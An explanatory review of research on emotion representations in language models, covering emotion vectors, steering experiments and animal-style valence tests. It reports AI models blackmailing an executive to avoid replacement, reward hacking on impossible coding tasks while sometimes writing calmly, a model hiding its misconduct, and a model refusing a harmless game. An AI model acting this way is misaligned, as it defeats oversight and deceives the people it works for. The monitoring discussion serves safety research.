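The result for each emotion is a list of numbers called an emotion vector. If the network's activity consisted of only three numbers, averaging (5, 2, 7) in stories about fear and (5, 4, 3) in all the stories, the "afraid" vector would be the difference, (0, −2, 4). Multiplying each of a new passage's numbers by the matching number in the vector and adding the results shows how strongly the passage activates the vector. A passage with activity (5, 3, 6) scores 18, and one with (5, 5, 2) scores −2. Steering means adding a multiple of the vector to the network's activity while it runs, to see how its behaviour changes.

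The vectors passed several checks. On ordinary documents, each responded most strongly to passages about the matching emotion. The "desperate" vector made words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely. Because a vector could pass both checks just by responding to emotional words, the researchers also wrote prompts in which only a number changed. In one, a user says they have taken Tylenol for back pain. As the stated dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply and the "calm" vector became less active.

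In another version, the user feels great, has no pain left and asks for help getting more. The early layers showed no clear difference between doses of 1,000 and 8,000 milligrams. In later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, so it was responding to the danger rather than to the user's stated mood.

The emotion vectors vary most along a direction that runs roughly from unpleasant to pleasant (valence), and next most along one that runs from low to high arousal. For the 45 emotions that also appeared in an older study of people, positions along these directions correlated with human ratings at 0.81 for valence and 0.66 for arousal. Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising, since even simple measures of word meaning might show a similar pattern.

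### Preferences among 64 activities

To test whether the vectors affect the model's preferences, the researchers wrote 64 activities and asked it to choose between the activities in each pair, in both orders, for a total of 4,032 questions. They converted the answers into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. "Be trusted with something important to someone" scored 2,465, formatting data into tables scored 1,374, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

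Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74). The researchers then steered the model while it read half of the activities. Steering with "blissful" raised the scores of those activities by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. Across 35 vectors, the size of the shift closely followed the vector's original correlation with the scores (a correlation of 0.85).

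Under the usual Elo formula, a gain of 212 points raises a 50% preference to 77%, and a loss of 303 lowers it to 15%. These are large effects, but an average gain of 212 would still leave fraud ranked far below formatting tables. The answers are also only stated preferences. It would take a different test to show whether a model would give something up to reach or avoid such a state.

The link with valence may not hold for every model. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, discusses a later Anthropic analysis that included Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. In that analysis, the emotions active on preferred tasks correlated fairly steadily with arousal (0.35 to 0.43), while their correlation with valence ranged from −0.14 to 0.22. Anthropic concluded that the readings reflected engagement more than pleasure.

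### Blackmail

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an email assistant at an invented company. It learns from the company's emails that another AI system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the change is having an affair. The researchers used an early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5. It resorted to blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios, while the released version rarely does so.

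The "desperate" vector first became active when the model read the executive's pleading emails. It rose again as the model wrote about having only seven minutes left and decided on blackmail, then returned to normal when the model went back to routine emails.

That sequence could be a coincidence, so the researchers steered the model with several vectors. The percentages in the table come from Jeong (2026), in *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*. (Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, give the same percentages but describe the "desperate" and "calm" vectors as changing together.)

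| Steering | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Blackmail in 22% of runs |
| More "desperate" | Blackmail in 72% |
| More "calm" | No blackmail |
| Less "calm" | Extreme replies, such as "IT'S BLACKMAIL OR DEATH" |
| Moderately more "anger" | More blackmail |
| Much more "anger" | The model tells the whole company about the affair |
| Less "nervous" | More blackmail |

Under strong anger, the model exposes the affair and so gives up its leverage. An evaluator who counted only blackmail would record this as an improvement, which is why a designer should use more than one measure. Nervousness seems to have held the model back, so a developer who removed every unpleasant emotion would remove that restraint too. Similarly, a designer using Byrnes's social drives could weaken the desire for approval and lose a check on sympathy.

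### Cheating without a trace

The other main test used programming tasks that no honest solution could pass. In one, the model had to write a function to add up a list of numbers in an impossibly short time. Its first solution was correct but too slow. It then identified a mathematical property shared by all the test lists and used it to write a shortcut. Writing a shortcut like this one, which passed the tests but would fail on other lists, is called reward hacking.

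Activation of the "desperate" vector started low, rose after each failure, jumped when the model considered cheating, and fell once the tests passed. On similar tasks, steering with the "desperate" vector increased cheating, and steering with the "calm" vector reduced it.

Reducing "calm" also increased cheating, and the model's writing became agitated. It interrupted itself in capital letters and asked, "What if I'm supposed to CHEAT?" Raising "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but the reasoning sometimes stayed composed and methodical. In those cases, someone reading the transcript would have found no signs of stress. They might have noticed the shortcut, but not what made the model more likely to take it.

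### No sign of a lasting mood

Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude's emotion vectors mostly represent whichever emotion matters for the words the model is currently reading or about to write. When Claude writes a story, the vectors represent the character's emotions and may return to representing Claude's own at the end. The study found no persistent state comparable to a mouse's fear, which lasts for a while after a door slams.

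The study used eight prompts in which the user's emotion differed from the one a good reply would express. Emotion readings at the end of the user's message had almost no correlation (0.11) with those just before the assistant's reply. The readings just before the reply predicted its emotional content better (0.87) than those from the user's message did (0.59). The model seems to prepare an emotional tone for its reply separately from registering the user's emotion.

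Earlier events still affect the model's emotion representations. In another test, a user says that their marriage has been either "really hard" or "really good" lately, then describes an anniversary party in the same words both times. In the later layers, the representations still differed between the two versions during the party description, and the difference was still pronounced just before the reply. A transformer can do this without a lasting mood because attention lets it use its processing of earlier text at every step.

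The researchers also tried to build a detector for a character's long-term emotional state. Hollowell (2026) recounts in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* that the passages that activated it most had little discernible emotional content, and that its readings on ordinary documents were very low. This doesn't prove that no such state exists, since the detector may have been a bad one.

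A mouse's hunger neurons leave behind a state that makes it eat more even half an hour after they stop firing, and changing the mouse's surroundings doesn't remove it. By contrast, if a model's "mood" has to be rebuilt from the conversation, an operator could presumably end a spiral of failed attempts by starting a new conversation with a short, neutral summary of the task.

### Is it an emotion if attention doesn't narrow?

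The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross argue that emotions both interpret a situation and reorganise how the mind works in response. Fear, for example, narrows attention, speeds up decisions, affects what a person remembers and lasts until the danger passes. Goldenberg and Gross accept that Claude does some of the interpreting but see no evidence of the reorganising. The network runs the same fixed sequence of calculations at every step, so in their view an emotion vector affects the output in the same way as any other information about the context.

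Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, reaches the similar but more cautious conclusion that steering shows the model uses the representations, but has not yet shown the coordinated changes in attention, memory and readiness to act that are typical of emotion.

Goldenberg and Gross object to the name "functional emotion", but they don't dispute the steering result that more "desperate" activity led to more blackmail. Their argument from the fixed calculations is also weaker than it looks, because a model can write more or less reasoning before it acts. Peiris reports that steering with emotion vectors changed how much Mythos Preview deliberated, which is at least comparable to a change in the speed of a decision.

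The larger gap is in attention, because the evidence from Claude covers the model's stated values and what it is ready to do, but not what it overlooks. People who saw a gun were worse at describing the robber's face. Researchers could test for a similar effect in Claude by placing an important but unrelated detail in one of Alex's emails and checking whether the model misses it more often under "afraid" steering.

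Goldenberg and Gross also point out that human emotions have no consistent signature in the brain, so a consistent "fear" vector looks to them more like knowledge of a concept than like an emotion. But each vector is an average over 1,200 stories, and averaging would produce one fixed direction even if the model's activity varied greatly from story to story. The existence of a vector is therefore weak evidence either way.

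### What word statistics can explain

A more technical objection is that the vectors may reflect which words tend to appear together. Barenholtz (2026) tested this in *World Properties without World Models* using static word vectors, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers based on the words that usually appear near it. Barenholtz represented each story by averaging the numbers for its words, which ignores their order.

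The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about 12 emotions that a smaller model had written under the same instructions, including the ban on naming the emotion. Such stories can still be full of related words, such as "funeral" and "tears" in a story about grief. On topics held back for testing, the averages identified the right emotion 41–51% of the time, compared with about 8% for random guessing. Given one story about an emotion and one about a different emotion, they ranked the matching story higher 84–88% of the time. Even the static vector for the emotion word alone, built without any stories, did so 75–80% of the time.

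These results weaken the evidence from stories that never name an emotion. Researchers can read the emotions in those stories from Claude's activity, but they can do much of the same with averaged word vectors, which don't depend on understanding the story. The Tylenol test is harder to explain this way, because the wording hardly changes while the danger does. Barenholtz says that averaged word vectors can't test such cases or the steering results. Word associations can't show whether changing a network's activity will change its decision to blackmail someone.

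### Emotions or situations?

Peiris accepts that steering works but questions whether the vectors represent emotions. The network may instead represent situations, such as being stuck with few options left, and the "desperate" vector may track these because people describe them in the language of desperation. Steering with the vector would then work only to the extent that the emotion and the situation occur together.

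Several findings fit this view. In tests of destructive actions by Mythos Preview, vectors for positive emotions increased such actions and those for negative emotions reduced them. Steering towards a "perfectionist" personality had much the same effect as steering towards "paranoia", although only paranoia is an emotional state. Peiris suggests that both put the model in a situation that calls for care.

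In another example, the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose while the model tried honestly and fell when it settled on a trivial trick. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as it presented a wrong proof. Peiris considers this odd for an emotion, since the model had achieved nothing, but people also feel satisfied with wrong answers if they believe them or are glad to be finished. Cheating while appearing calm isn't decisive either, because a desperate person can do the same.

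*Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) reports that, in models that process images, emotion steering also changed whether a model judged a picture safe or dangerous, while its judgement of a person's gender stayed largely the same. This result is compatible with both readings, because either an emotion or a representation of the situation would be expected to alter judgements of danger.

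Peiris proposes a better test, which is to check whether the emotion vectors were active when Mythos Preview hid its own misconduct. Anthropic documented such episodes and analysed them with a tool that splits a network's activity into many separate features. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but the company didn't report the activation of the emotion vectors. If that activation didn't change, emotion vectors couldn't measure the activity most relevant to safety.

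### Other models

Hollowell repeated the first half of the study on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model trained only to predict text, using 205,200 new stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote to the original design. Valence was again the main direction and had a correlation of 0.72 with human ratings. Arousal reached 0.67, but only in later layers and with all 171 emotions included, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) also found both dimensions in three other models. These results support the idea that the representations come from learning to predict text. They also partly support Barenholtz, because Gemma's fixed starting values for each token already had a valence correlation of 0.48, before the network had processed any context.

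Hollowell ran no steering tests, but Jeong ran them on nine much smaller models, with 124 million to 3 billion parameters. Steering changed the emotional tone of the text in all nine, and a separate emotion classifier confirmed the intended shift in 37 of 40 cases. In GPT-2, doubling a weak "calm" signal cut the estimated probability that a passage was angry from 94.5% to 4.1%.

The small models' vectors were less orderly than Claude's. The vectors for "happy" and "sad" never pointed in opposite directions, although this may partly be because all activity in such networks tends to point the same way. Stronger steering often ruined the text. Some models repeated a single word, and one switched to Chinese and produced the word for "invade" under "hostile" steering. Jeong's experiments replicate the effect on tone but don't test blackmail or cheating. In work on Mythos Preview that comes closer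 to such a test, Anthropic found that an emotion's effect depends on the kind of misconduct.

### An angry gambler

In ordinary use, emotion reaches a model through text rather than through steering inside the network. In July 2026, Ho, Zhu and colleagues reported in *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* how a model plays the Iowa Gambling Task, a card game psychologists use to study decisions, after it imagines an emotional scene. The player draws 100 cards from four decks. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money in the long run because of large penalties, while the other two pay $50 a card and make money overall.

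The researchers ran four open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, in three kinds of agent. Most comparisons between emotional and neutral games showed no significant difference, although earlier research had found that mood affects how quickly people learn the game.

Anger had some effects in particular combinations. When one model had started badly, anger made it less likely to switch to the better decks in the next 20 rounds. Anger made another model settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier, but it made the first model settle later in the same kind of agent. These effects did not make play consistently better or worse. With so many combinations, a few of the differences may be due to chance.

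The results are consistent with the steering experiments, since steering can hold a vector at a high level, while the influence of an imagined scene may soon fade. That fading would be expected if the vectors follow the current text, which is all about cards after a few rounds. Measuring the "angry" vector during the game would show whether it fades. If it stays active and the play still doesn't change, the vectors matter less for decisions than the blackmail test suggests.

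### Monitoring for desperation

Anthropic proposes using the emotion vectors as an early warning. If "desperate" or "panic" activity rises sharply while a model is working, the system could apply extra checks to its output. A single signal might cover many kinds of misconduct that nobody had thought to list, and it could catch cases where the text looks calm.

False alarms would be common, because the same vectors respond to other people's emotions. The "desperate" vector became active when the model merely read the executive's emails, and also when Claude noticed during a coding session that it was using up its token budget. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's behaviour and risks, reports strong negative readings when users are in distress. Suppose a model cheats in 1 of every 1,000 sessions, and an alarm catches 90% of those but also goes off in 5% of honest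 sessions. In 10,000 sessions, the alarm would catch 9 of the 10 sessions with cheating and go off falsely in about 500 others. That might be acceptable if each alarm triggers a quick automatic check, but not if it stops the work.

The readings are also unreliable for single words. Hollowell looked at the documents that activated each Gemma vector most. Of the 148 that contained the emotion word, the strongest reading fell on that word in only 9. Sixteen vectors related to fear mostly responded to the same few passages, as if they all detected a racing heart. The vectors did find emotional passages, so a monitor should average readings over a stretch of text, but it shouldn't rely on fine distinctions, such as between "frightened" and "scared".

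Missed cases are the more serious problem. A distress alarm would not go off if the model did something destructive while its positive-emotion vectors were active, as Mythos Preview did. It might also miss calm, deliberate concealment. Desperation is a reasonable warning sign of cheating after repeated failure, where the evidence is strongest, but a low reading does not prove that a model is behaving well.

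### Training for composure

Anthropic also advises developers not to train models to hide emotional expression. Such training might teach a model to conceal its emotion representations without removing them, and the model might then learn to conceal other things. When researchers steered the model, it sometimes cheated while its text stayed composed, which shows that text can fail to reflect internal activity. Because steering produced this mismatch, the result doesn't show that training would too. Researchers could test this by penalising emotional language in one copy of a model, leaving another copy unchanged, and comparing the activity of their emotion vectors on impossible tasks.

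Training on the vectors themselves calls for similar caution. If developers rewarded a model for calm readings, it might learn to produce them without becoming less likely to cheat. The developers could then no longer rely on the readings to monitor it.

The third proposal is to choose training text that shows people staying resilient under pressure and sympathetic without losing their composure. This resembles Hinton's idea of curated training data, and Hollowell's results give it some support, since the emotional structure was present before any assistant training. Later training also matters, since in Sonnet 4.5 it made "gloomy" and "reflective" more active and "enthusiastic" and "exasperated" less active. Neither study tested the effect of changing the training text, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

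Calm reduced both blackmail and cheating in Sonnet 4.5, but nervousness also reduced blackmail, and negative emotions made Mythos Preview pause to reason before it did damage. Stories about people who never worry could therefore teach the wrong lesson. A better example might be an engineer who fails a test ten times without panicking, tells the client that the task can't be done as specified, and still hesitates before deleting anything.

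## Do language models act on good and bad states? A test borrowed from animal research

A hungry animal in a warm burrow has to decide whether food is worth going out into the cold for, although food and warmth share no common unit. One proposal is that pleasure and pain provide a common currency. The animal compares how good the meal would be with how bad the cold would be, and goes out if the expected pleasure outweighs the discomfort. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, cite experiments that fit this idea, in which people trade off exposure to cold against money and animals tolerate more extreme temperatures to get tastier food.

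### Paying points to avoid pain

Keeling and colleagues looked for such trade-offs in nine language models of the time. Each model had to choose 1, 2 or 3 and would earn that many points. When only points were at stake, every model chose 3 in all 50 runs. The researchers then told the models that choosing 3 would also bring a moment of pain, or that choosing 2 would also bring a moment of pleasure. They varied the intensity, using either a scale from 1 to 10 or words ranging from "extremely mild" to "excruciating" for pain and "exhilarating" for pleasure.

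A model that weighs pain against points should stop choosing 3 once the pain is intense enough. GPT-4o did so on the numerical scale, where each extra unit of pain multiplied the odds of choosing 3 by 0.2. For example, if the odds are 5 to 1 in favour of 3 at one level, they are even at the next and 5 to 1 against at the one after.

Four of the nine models made this kind of trade-off in at least one version of the game. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided even the mildest pain but almost always preferred a point to the greatest pleasure. Keeling and colleagues suspect that safety training explains some of this, because a model trained to avoid harm may reject any option that mentions pain. Claude 3 Opus refused to play in all 50 runs that offered "extremely intense" pleasure, and one of its refusals mentioned addictive substances.

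A common currency should also produce consistent trade-offs. Suppose a model is only just willing to give up a point to avoid level 4 pain, and only just willing to give one up for level 7 pleasure. It should then accept level 4 pain for level 8 pleasure, but not for level 6. The experiment didn't test that exchange, and the models' choices depended heavily on wording. Only Command R+ traded points against both pain and pleasure on both scales, and even that model went back to choosing 3 when the pain was "excruciating".

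The pain in this game exists only in the prompt. A model could play the game by predicting what a person would choose, without entering a good or bad state itself. Keeling and colleagues accept that the models may represent how strongly pain motivates people without being motivated by it.

### Tracing the choice inside a model

Bianco and Shiller (2026), in *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs*, gave the same game to a small Google model, Gemma-2-9B, and examined the first 16 of its 42 layers. They could perfectly distinguish prompts about pain from prompts about pleasure using the network's activity, starting in the earliest layers. Much of that signal may come from the words themselves, since counting words alone scored 0.74 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

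They could also read the intensity fairly accurately, but the model's choices hardly depended on it. The model avoided the painful option at every intensity. It gave up a point for pleasure about 98% of the time when the prompt stated the intensity as a number, and almost never when the prompt described it in words. A network can therefore contain detailed information about how bad something is without using it to decide.

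Bianco and Shiller tested whether the information influenced the model's choices by steering the model along the direction that separates pleasure from pain. Weak steering had no effect. Without steering, when the choice was only between 2 and 3, the model's average preference for 2 corresponded to a probability of about 78%. The strongest steering towards pleasure raised this to 90%, and the strongest towards pain lowered it to 42%. At one layer, the same steering had the opposite effect. Removing the pleasure–pain component instead of adding to it lowered the probability only to about 75%.

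These effects are weak. Steering directly towards the digit 2 moved the preference about 50 times as far. Very strong steering can also push a network into states it would never otherwise reach. Bianco and Shiller conclude that the influence is spread over many components, and they list several explanations that involve no experience, such as learned associations with the word "pain".

### Two rooms for a rat

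Animal researchers can't ask a rat to imagine pain, so they put it in a good or bad state and watch what it does later. *Drug-Induced Conditioned Place Preference and Its Practical Use* (McKendrick and Graziane, 2020) reviews one such method, conditioned place preference. The apparatus has two compartments with different walls and floors.

1. The rat explores both compartments, and the researchers record how long it spends in each.
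2. They inject a drug and shut the rat in one compartment. At another time they inject a harmless liquid and shut it in the other.
3. They let the rat move freely without the drug. If it now spends more time where it had the drug, they infer that the drug was rewarding.

The method also works for unpleasant states. *“Bedside-to-Bench” Behavioral Outcomes in Animal Models of Pain* describes rodents that avoided a compartment where they had been injected with formalin or acetic acid. A painkiller suppressed this avoidance.

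The result can be hard to interpret. Animals in chronic pain come to prefer the place where they received a painkiller, so a preference may reflect relief rather than pleasure. The result also depends on timing, since rats preferred a compartment they entered within five minutes of a cocaine injection but avoided one they entered after 15 minutes. A drug that makes rats restless may drive them out of a compartment they like, while a drug that makes them groom may keep them in one whether or not they like it. In people, though, volunteers' reactions to amphetamine predicted how much they later liked the room where they had taken it, which supports the usual interpretation.

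### Two zones for a language model

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, adapted this test for seven open models. For the places, they used "zones" with arbitrary labels such as N1 and W6. The arbitrary labels avoid a problem in an experiment by Sofroniew and colleagues, who used emotion vectors to change Claude's ranking of activities. Those activities already had meanings, which the steering might have altered.

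In a typical session, the researchers tell the model which zone it is in and ask it to write a few sentences about its experience there. The model visits each zone six times, in mixed order. During visits to one zone, the researchers steer it with a valence vector. They built this vector from first-person passages about good states, such as contentment and relief, and bad ones, such as dread and weariness. They then switch the steering off and ask the model which zone it would like to continue in.

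The model OLMo-2-32B wrote about oppressive silence and flickering lights in zone N1, where it was negatively steered. It wrote about music and laughter in zone W6, where it was not steered, and chose to continue there. That choice alone would prove little, because anyone who read those descriptions would probably choose W6.

### Separating the words from the stored state

A transformer stores intermediate results for each piece of text it processes in the KV cache. When it writes the next word, it uses these stored results instead of processing the whole conversation again. Steering can therefore affect a later choice by changing either the words the model writes or the results it stores. Berg and Kaiser separated these two effects by controlling when the steering was on.

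| Arrangement | While the model writes | While it builds the stored state | What can influence the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original session | Steering on | Steering on | Words and stored state |
| Same words, processed again | Steering on | Steering off | Words only |
| Fixed text | Steering off | Steering on | Stored state only |

In OLMo-2-32B, the words alone shifted the model's choice. The shift was generally larger with the original stored state, so steering also had an effect beyond that of the words. The fixed-text arrangement confirms this. Every condition uses identical words that the model wrote without steering, and the model still favoured a zone more when the dose during its visits there was more positive. The stored state's effect was about the same size in both tests, and the two estimates differed detectably in only three of the seven models, by 11–16%.

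In one published session, OLMo-2-32B described zone W6 as cosy and zone H0 as sterile, and without steering it preferred W6 at odds of about 6 to 1. With the same words but positive steering during the W6 visits, the odds rose to about 34 to 1. This raised the probability of choosing W6 from 86% to 97%, so the model was likely to choose W6 either way. The same shift would matter more between two zones the model was equally likely to choose, where it would turn even odds into nearly 6 to 1.

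A lasting trace is not special to valence. *Improving Activation Steering*, a project page about steering chatbots, explains that any steered state gets stored and reused in later turns, which can gradually make a conversation less coherent. Berg and Kaiser therefore had to show that the content of the trace mattered:

- Negative steering made a zone less attractive, and could reverse a preference even when the words favoured that zone.
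- When they asked which zone the model would avoid, the effect changed direction.
- Steering along random directions, or along directions for indoor and outdoor, large and small, or fast and slow, generally had smaller effects.
- The effect remained when the model wrote nothing during its visits and saw only the name of the zone.

They also asked the models to repeat a passage about each zone word for word. Most could still do so accurately after strong steering, which suggests the steering had not simply scrambled their record of the text.

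### Which models, and from what stage of training?

Berg and Kaiser report the effect in all seven models in their abstract, but in their discussion they report influence through both words and stored state in only five. The clearest exception was Gemma-3-27B, which avoided a zone after any kind of steering, and more so at higher doses. It also responded strongly to random directions, so its choices can't be attributed to valence. Qwen3-32B showed the effect only after repeated visits. After a single visit, its response was no larger than its response to random steering. Strong steering also impaired recall of passages in Gemma-3-27B and Mistral-24B. The effect is therefore common but not universal among these models, all of which are much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026.

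OLMo's developers publish copies of the model from several stages of training. Berg and Kaiser ran the same transcripts through four of these copies to see when the effect appears. In the first, which had learned only to predict text, both the words and the stored state had little influence on the choice. Their influence grew after training on example answers. It came close to its final size after direct preference optimisation, which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. A last stage of reinforcement learning did not increase it further.

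The valence vector hardly changed between stages. The vectors from the first and last copies had a similarity of 0.995, where 1 means an identical direction. Training therefore seems to have connected an existing representation to the model's choices. Berg and Kaiser suggest that during preference training a model learns to associate positive representations with the answers its trainers prefer.

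This counts against the idea that the effect comes only from human text, in which people return to places they enjoyed, because the first copy was trained on that text too and barely showed the effect. But a model that only predicts text is also bad at following instructions, and the first copy made little use even of plainly cheerful or gloomy descriptions, so it may have been worse at answering the question. Asking each copy a neutral question, such as which zone had more people in it, would show how much of the change comes from a general improvement in answering.

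### When someone else visits the zone

If the test works for a model as it does for a rat, the model's choice should depend mainly on what happened during its own visits. Berg and Kaiser checked this by attributing some of the visits to a person called Maya. They steered the model while it processed either its own visit or Maya's, then asked it to choose a zone for itself. In the table, 1 means that steering during Maya's visits affected the choice exactly as much as steering during the model's own.

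| Version of the test | OLMo-2-32B | Qwen2.5-32B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate conversations, asked where to stay or leave | 1.08 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| Separate conversations, told it will be sent to one zone | 1.11 | 1.20 | 0.69 |
| Both visitors in one conversation | 0.88 | 0.80 | Not reported |

In the first version, it made almost no difference whose visit it was. This would be like a rat preferring a compartment just as strongly when a different rat had received the drug there. The simplest explanation is that steering gives the zone's name a good or bad association, which the model uses when it chooses. A person might also favour a place where a friend had been happy, so the result doesn't rule out that the model has a stake of its own, but the main experiment can't show that it does.

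The last row slightly supports the motivational reading. When both visitors appeared in the same conversation, the model's own visits had somewhat more effect than Maya's, though hers still had at least 80% as much. Berg and Kaiser say nobody yet knows whether a language model has any valence representation that applies only to itself.

### Removing bad states without seeking good ones

Place preference is only one kind of evidence that a state matters to an animal. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* describes a proposal to also look for animals that give themselves painkillers or make sacrifices to get them. Berg and Kaiser ran a comparable test on OLMo-2-32B. They steered the model for two turns, then gave it one tool that cleared any adjustment to its processing and another that applied one. On later turns, they reapplied the steering unless the model used a tool to change it.

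| Steering imposed | How often the model cleared it |
|---|---|
| Full negative dose | About 35% of turns |
| Half negative dose | About 21% |
| Random direction | About 7% |
| Positive doses | 4–5% |

The model cleared negative steering far more often than random steering, so it was not just rejecting any interference. But it showed no clear tendency to seek out the positive state, known as wireheading. After a full dose of positive steering, it used the other tool to bring the steering back in 13.5% of conversations, compared with 10% when it had received no steering, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

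That contrast resembles the behavior of an animal that escapes pain but doesn't pursue pleasure, though the experiment's design may have produced some of it. The instructions included a description of what the clearing tool did, but for the other tool they included only a note that trying it would reveal its effect. The model may therefore have lacked the information that this tool would restore the earlier state, whereas a rat learns the connection through repeated pairings.

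Word association could also explain the removals more simply. In the zone test, the steering was off when the model chose. In the removal test, it was still on when the model cleared it, so the negative pattern could have directly made words such as "reset" more likely, as the "desperate" vector made "bankrupt" more likely in Claude. In the removal conversation that Berg and Kaiser publish, the model cleared the steering while stating that it had no personal experiences. To test for word association, researchers could give the two tools meaningless names, let the model learn what each does, and switch the steering off before it chooses. If the model still picked the tool that prevents negative steering, word association would not explain the choice.

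Berg and Kaiser mention two related experiments. In one, Qwen models with access to several steering vectors did not use them during ordinary tasks, but sometimes did after a simulated user had repeatedly rejected their work. In the other, a model could press a button to remove a pain-related vector, but doing so lowered its performance on a task. This trade-off makes the test more demanding because it shows how much performance the model will give up to remove the vector.

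### What this means for control, and for experience

The fixed-text result is the most useful for someone who wants to control a model. Two models given the same transcript can make different choices because of what happened while they processed it. The hunger neurons in Chen and colleagues' mice had a similar after-effect. An operator who suspects that steering has had a lasting effect can remove it by having the model process the text again without steering.

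The experiment shows that if reading something puts a model in a more negative state, that state can affect a later choice unrelated to what it read. It doesn't show that conversations normally contain a mood independent of their words, because in ordinary use the model computes its stored state from the text alone, and the same model given the same full text will build essentially the same state. The choices tested so far have been between meaningless labels. Berg and Kaiser propose repeating the test with tasks, to see whether a bad state during one job makes a model avoid similar jobs later.

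None of these designs can show whether a model feels anything. Keeling and colleagues explain that when a rat trades comfort for food, the case that it feels something rests partly on its similarity to people, who have a related midbrain and cortex and make such trades because of how they feel. The case is weaker for bees, whose brains are very different, and weaker still for a language model, which learned from people's descriptions of pleasure and pain. Berg and Kaiser respond to the objection that the effect is only a learned link between positive representations and rewarded behaviour. They point out that scientists explain reinforcement in animals in much the same way and don't take that as evidence that animals have no stake in their states. Their reply answers the objection but gives no reason to think that language models have experiences, since the same link could exist in a system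 that feels nothing.
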